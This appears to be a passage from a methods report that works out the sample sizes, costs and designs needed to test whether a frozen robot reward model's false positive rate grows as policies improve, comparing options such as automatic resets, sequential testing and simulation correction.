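Suppose the reward model passes a share *p*₁ of the first generation's failures and *p*₂ of the last generation's. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second figure is the test's *power*. To meet both, each generation needs about

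*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

failures. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 failures. A rise from 20% to 40% needs only 79, because the size of the rise is squared.

| Policy's success rate | Rollouts to detect a rise from 20% to 30% | Rollouts to detect a rise from 20% to 40% |
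|---|---|---|
| 30% | 410 | 110 |
| 80% | 1,450 | 400 |
| 95% | 5,800 | 1,600 |

For comparison, the physical drawer trials by Luo and colleagues produced 107 failures from the starting policy and 96 after training on true completion. These counts are enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 38% on one task.

These figures are for detecting any rise, but the proposed decision rule requires the rise to exceed a margin, which means subtracting the margin from the rise before squaring. With a margin of 10 points, a rise from 20% to 40% needs about 310 failures per generation instead of 79. A true rise of exactly 10 points would nearly always come out as undecided, however many rollouts the laboratory ran. To show that the reward model is keeping pace, the whole interval must fall below the margin, which takes about 250 failures per generation if the rate stays at 20%.

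The bundles change the calculation too. They give every generation the same number of rollouts, so the weak policy supplies far more failures than the strong one. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the success rates, the number of bundles is

*N* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *s*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *s*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

If the policies succeed 30% and 80% of the time, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 1,000 bundles, or 2,000 rollouts. Collecting exactly 290 failures from each policy would take about 1,860 rollouts. Bundling therefore requires roughly 8% more rollouts, which seems justified because it protects against changes in the laboratory.

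### Failures on the same task resemble each other

The formulas assume that every failure is independent, but ten failures to close the same laptop provide less evidence than ten independent failures would. If the reward model can't detect a small gap under the lid, it may score all ten as successes.

The usual correction multiplies the number of failures by

1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation,

where *m* is the number of failures per task. The correlation is 0 if the verdict on one failure says nothing about the verdict on another from the same task, and 1 if all failures on a task get the same verdict.

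Suppose there are ten failures per task and the correlation is 0.1. The multiplier is then 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the required number of failures rises from 290 to about 550. For a policy with 80% success, the required number of rollouts rises from 1,450 to about 2,750.

The extra failures must come from new tasks, because more failures on the old ones would increase *m*. With a correlation of 0.1, five tasks can't provide more information than 50 independent failures, even with unlimited rollouts. Twenty tasks raise this limit to 200. A laboratory that can run 1,000 rollouts should therefore use 20 tasks with 50 rollouts each rather than five tasks with 200 each.

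Matching the tasks across generations removes some of the reward model's error from the comparison. If the model scores laptop tasks too high by the same amount for both generations, the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, leaving only the variation between tasks in how much the rate changes. The multiplier is therefore too pessimistic for a matched test, but we don't know by how much because nobody seems to have published this correlation for a robot reward model.

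### Robots and operators

A DROID set-up with a Franka arm costs about $20,000, according to DROID's *Shopping List*. The arm accounts for $10,500 and the gripper for $4,700, and the rest goes on cameras, computers and a mobile desk. The list is undated, so current prices may be higher.

The SO-101 is much cheaper. Prices start at $100 and rise to $500 for better-equipped or assembled versions, according to heise online's *Hugging Face reveals construction plans for 100-dollar AI robot arm*. IRVL's *Bill of materials* for an SO-101 benchmark lists a complete evaluation rig at about $1,050, including two cameras, test objects and a $150 light box, which would help keep the lighting constant.

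Labour is harder to estimate because published rates differ so much. Nguyen and colleagues employed up to 30 full-time operators during RoboColosseum's 41 days, and the two tracks together produced about 13,900 rollouts. That is about 11 rollouts per operator per day if all 30 worked every day. The true rate was probably higher, since there were not always 30 operators and they presumably had days off, but it is still low for fixed tasks with time limits of 20 to 90 seconds. Operators probably spent most of their time travelling between sites, inventing tasks and arranging scenes.

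At the other extreme, *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, took more than 2,500 rollouts and more than 100 hours of human work. That is roughly 25 rollouts an hour, or 200 in an eight-hour day.

The frozen-reward experiment should fall between these rates. Its tasks stay in one laboratory, but operators have to match starting positions, photograph each scene and record for a fixed time. The estimates below assume six minutes per rollout and six hours of running in an eight-hour day, which gives 60 rollouts a day. They also assume an operator costs $40 an hour including overheads, or $320 a day. A laboratory should replace both figures with its own after a day of practice.

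On these assumptions, a rollout costs about $5.30 in labour. A usable failure costs about $8 if the policy succeeds in 30% of rollouts, $27 at 80% and $107 at 95%. The 5,800 rollouts in the first table would take 580 robot hours and 97 operator days, and cost about $31,000 in labour. That is more than the price of the Franka, and buying an SO-101 instead would reduce the combined cost of labour and robot by only a little over a third.

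### Harder tasks and fewer generations

The easiest way to save money is to choose tasks on which the strongest policy still fails often. Collecting 290 failures from that policy takes about 1,450 rollouts on tasks where it succeeds 80% of the time, but about 580 where it succeeds 50% of the time.

But the failures also have to be informative, unlike most of those on RoboColosseum's hardest open tasks. A task that defeats the strongest policy half the time may also leave the weakest one moving its arm aimlessly, which makes the first generation's false positive rate look unusually low. The tasks chosen from the pilot trials should therefore be ones where the strongest policy gets close but sometimes fails, and the weakest at least reaches the right object.

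Testing two generations instead of four roughly halves the robot time but can't show a trend. For a small laboratory, this is probably better than running fewer trials on each of four generations, because too few failures per generation would show neither a trend nor a clear difference.

### Automatic resets

Automation could save even more. AutoEval runs about 500 rollouts in 24 hours on one robot, and completed about 850 on its drawer scene. People had to step in only three times during that day-long run. Zhou and colleagues estimate that doing a day's automatic trials by hand would take about 16 hours.

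The robot is a WidowX arm that costs less than $3,500. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work, most of it spent recording about 100 demonstrations of resetting the scene. A laboratory with 20 suitable tasks could set them all up in 20 to 60 hours.

People or sensors would still have to label the outcomes. A person spending one minute on each recorded rollout could label 500 in a little over eight hours. In a check of 50 automatic trials, AutoEval wrongly counted three as successes. Wan and colleagues found that, across robot scorers in general, cheaper and more frequent verdicts tend to be less credible.

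Automatic resets must also keep working when the policy changes. The reset program learns from the end states its developers expect, and a stronger policy may leave objects in places a weaker one never reached, such as inside a closed drawer. The program also returns objects to a range of positions rather than one exact arrangement, so the experiment would lose the close matching within bundles. It could still alternate the policies, as Zhou and colleagues did.

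Long runs strain cheap hardware. After about eight hours, the WidowX's motors overheated and the measured success rate of an unchanged policy began to fall. Zhou and colleagues now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Without these pauses, a policy tested mostly late in a run could look weaker than it is.

### Stopping early

If an early difference is large, finishing all the planned trials may be a waste. But running an ordinary statistical test after every few trials and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms, since each test is another chance to be wrong.

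*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test designed to avoid this. The experimenters fix a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm among all the checks up to that maximum. After each pair of trials, they use the test to decide whether to stop or continue.

On a towel-folding task, one checkpoint succeeded in 56% of 50 physical trials and a later one in 92%. STEP needed about 20 trials of each to detect the difference. On a task with a carrot and a plate, 100 trials of each policy were not enough to establish whether differences of 8 and 9 percentage points were real. In simulation, STEP used up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential method.

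To apply STEP to a reward model, the experimenters would feed in failures instead of rollouts, recording whether the reward model passed each one. This creates some difficulties:

- STEP assumes independent trials from a fixed distribution, so clusters of similar failures could make it stop too soon.
- It tests for any difference, whereas the decision rule requires a rise larger than the margin. The experimenters would need a modified version.
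- Someone has to score the videos while the trials are still running. That person should work separately and tell the operators only whether to continue.

The policies must also stay the same throughout. If a developer replaces a checkpoint halfway through, the earlier failures came from a different policy, so the count has to start again. Early stopping is most useful for a large rise, such as from 10% to 50%. For a rise near the margin, the experiment will probably run to its maximum.

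### Simulation corrected by real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use many simulated trials to reduce the number of physical ones. Their method, SureSim, runs some trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result).

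The first average comes from many simulated trials, and the second from the matched pairs. If the average simulated score is 70% and the robot scores on average 10 points lower than in simulation in the matched pairs, the estimate is 60%.

The correction has its own uncertainty, so the method saves trials only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. If the real and simulated results have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues saved more than 25% of the physical trials with a diffusion policy, where the correlation was 0.72, and about 20% with π0, where it was 0.59.

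In a third test, Badithela and colleagues left out the starting position on which π0 did worst, which raised its success rate. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator's results distinguished hard positions from easy ones but didn't predict which of the easier attempts would fail. Studies of improving policies could run into the same problem, because a stronger policy may make most positions easy.

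The correction is also specific to one policy. A simulator with slippery objects may underestimate the performance of a policy that grips loosely but be accurate for one that grips firmly. Each generation therefore needs its own matched trials, because reusing the first generation's correction could create a false trend.

SureSim estimates average performance, and adapting it to estimate false positives would be harder. The simulator would have to produce the right kinds of failure, and the reward model would have to score simulated images the same as real ones. The saving is at most about a quarter, so this is unlikely to be worth the trouble unless the laboratory already has a good simulation of its tasks.

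### Labelling the high scores first

Every false positive is a rollout that the reward model passed, so a laboratory could label all the passes and only a random sample of the rejected rollouts. It would use the sample to estimate how many rejected rollouts were failures, which it needs for the denominator of the false positive rate.

Suppose the reward model passes 90% of successful rollouts and 20% of failed ones. In 1,000 rollouts from a policy with a 30% success rate, it passes 410. Labelling those and a sample of 100 rejected rollouts takes 510 labels instead of 1,000. At an 80% success rate, it passes 760, so the same method takes 860 labels. The saving falls from 49% to 14% as the policy improves.

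The method saves no robot time, and an operator at the robot can record a first label in seconds, so it is most useful for old recordings that someone has to watch from the beginning. Each generation needs a new random sample because the share of failures among rejected rollouts changes with the policy. Raters should see passes and rejections mixed.

### Why cheap rankings don't help

Ranking policies takes few trials. Atreya and colleagues got a good ranking of RoboArena's seven policies from about 100 pairwise comparisons, or 200 rollouts, which is about 29 per policy. A policy with 80% success would fail about six times in 29 attempts, which is far too few failures to measure a false positive rate.

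RoboColosseum reduces the number further with *active matchmaking*, which favours the pairs of systems for which one more comparison would remove the most uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking from 400 to 500 comparisons chosen this way agreed with about 90% of the final order. Choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000 comparisons to reach the same agreement.

Matchmaking would assign the frozen-reward experiment's trials to the wrong pairs of policies. The first and last generations differ most in strength, so their order would become clear quickly and matchmaking would stop comparing them, even though the main measure depends on their failures. Policies of nearly equal strength would get many trials, but comparing them provides little evidence about whether errors grow with skill.

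### Three versions with prices

All three versions below start from a false positive rate of 20% and use 80% power. A second rater spends two minutes on each recorded failure and, in the new trials, on one in ten successes. The prices exclude computing and researchers' salaries.

The *retrospective pilot* uses RoboArena's recordings of one weak and one strong policy, with 612 rollouts each. If the policies succeed 20% and 50% of the time and fail independently, both will fail on about 245 tasks. People would have to watch all 1,224 videos, at about two minutes each, to establish the final outcomes.

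The *two-generation test* runs 600 bundles on 20 tasks, using policies with success rates of 30% and 60%. The *four-generation study* runs 1,500 bundles on 30 tasks, using policies whose success rates rise from 30% to 80%. In both, the laboratory trains the policies on increasing amounts of data and records 100 demonstrations per task, at three minutes each. The calculations use a correlation of 0.05, which is lower than in the earlier example because matching the tasks removes part of the resemblance.

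| | Retrospective pilot | Two generations | Four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rollouts | None | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Robot hours, with demonstrations | None | 220 | 750 |
| Operator days | None | 37 | 125 |
| Labour, with second rater | $2,700 | $12,700 | $44,000 |
| Total with a new Franka | $2,700 | $33,000 | $64,000 |
| Total with a new SO-101 rig | $2,700 | $14,000 | $45,000 |
| Smallest detectable rise | 11 points | 13 points | 11 points |
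| Smallest rise likely to count as widening, with a 10-point margin | 21 points | 24 points | 21 points |

The SO-101 totals don't include the second arm an operator would use to record demonstrations. That arm should add at most a few hundred dollars.

The pilot looks inexpensive, but it has all the weaknesses of the RoboArena archive. A rise of 11 points in the pilot would justify new trials, but it would not show what happens with current policies.

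The four-generation study uses five times as many rollouts as the two-generation test, but the smallest detectable rise is only slightly lower because its strongest policy fails just 300 times in 1,500 attempts, compared with 240 times in 600 for the stronger policy in the two-generation test. The extra money mainly pays for measuring a trend across generations and testing a more capable policy. If that policy succeeded 95% of the time, the smallest rise detectable with the same 6,000 rollouts would be about 17 points.

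For most laboratories, the two-generation test is the best value. It is large enough to detect a rise that would matter for a robot relying on the score, and one operator could finish it in about two months.

A laboratory without a robot may not need to buy one. RoboArena gives researchers one comparison of their own policy for each comparison they run for others, and some institutions sponsor free evaluations for people who have no robot. Because its evaluators choose their own tasks, RoboArena suits ranking policies better than running a matched test. RoboColosseum has promised 10,000 free hours of evaluation, shared among its academic partners. The four-generation study's trials would use 6% of those hours at ten rollouts an hour, or more than 40% at about 11 rollouts in an eight-hour day, the slowest pace implied by RoboColosseum's figures.
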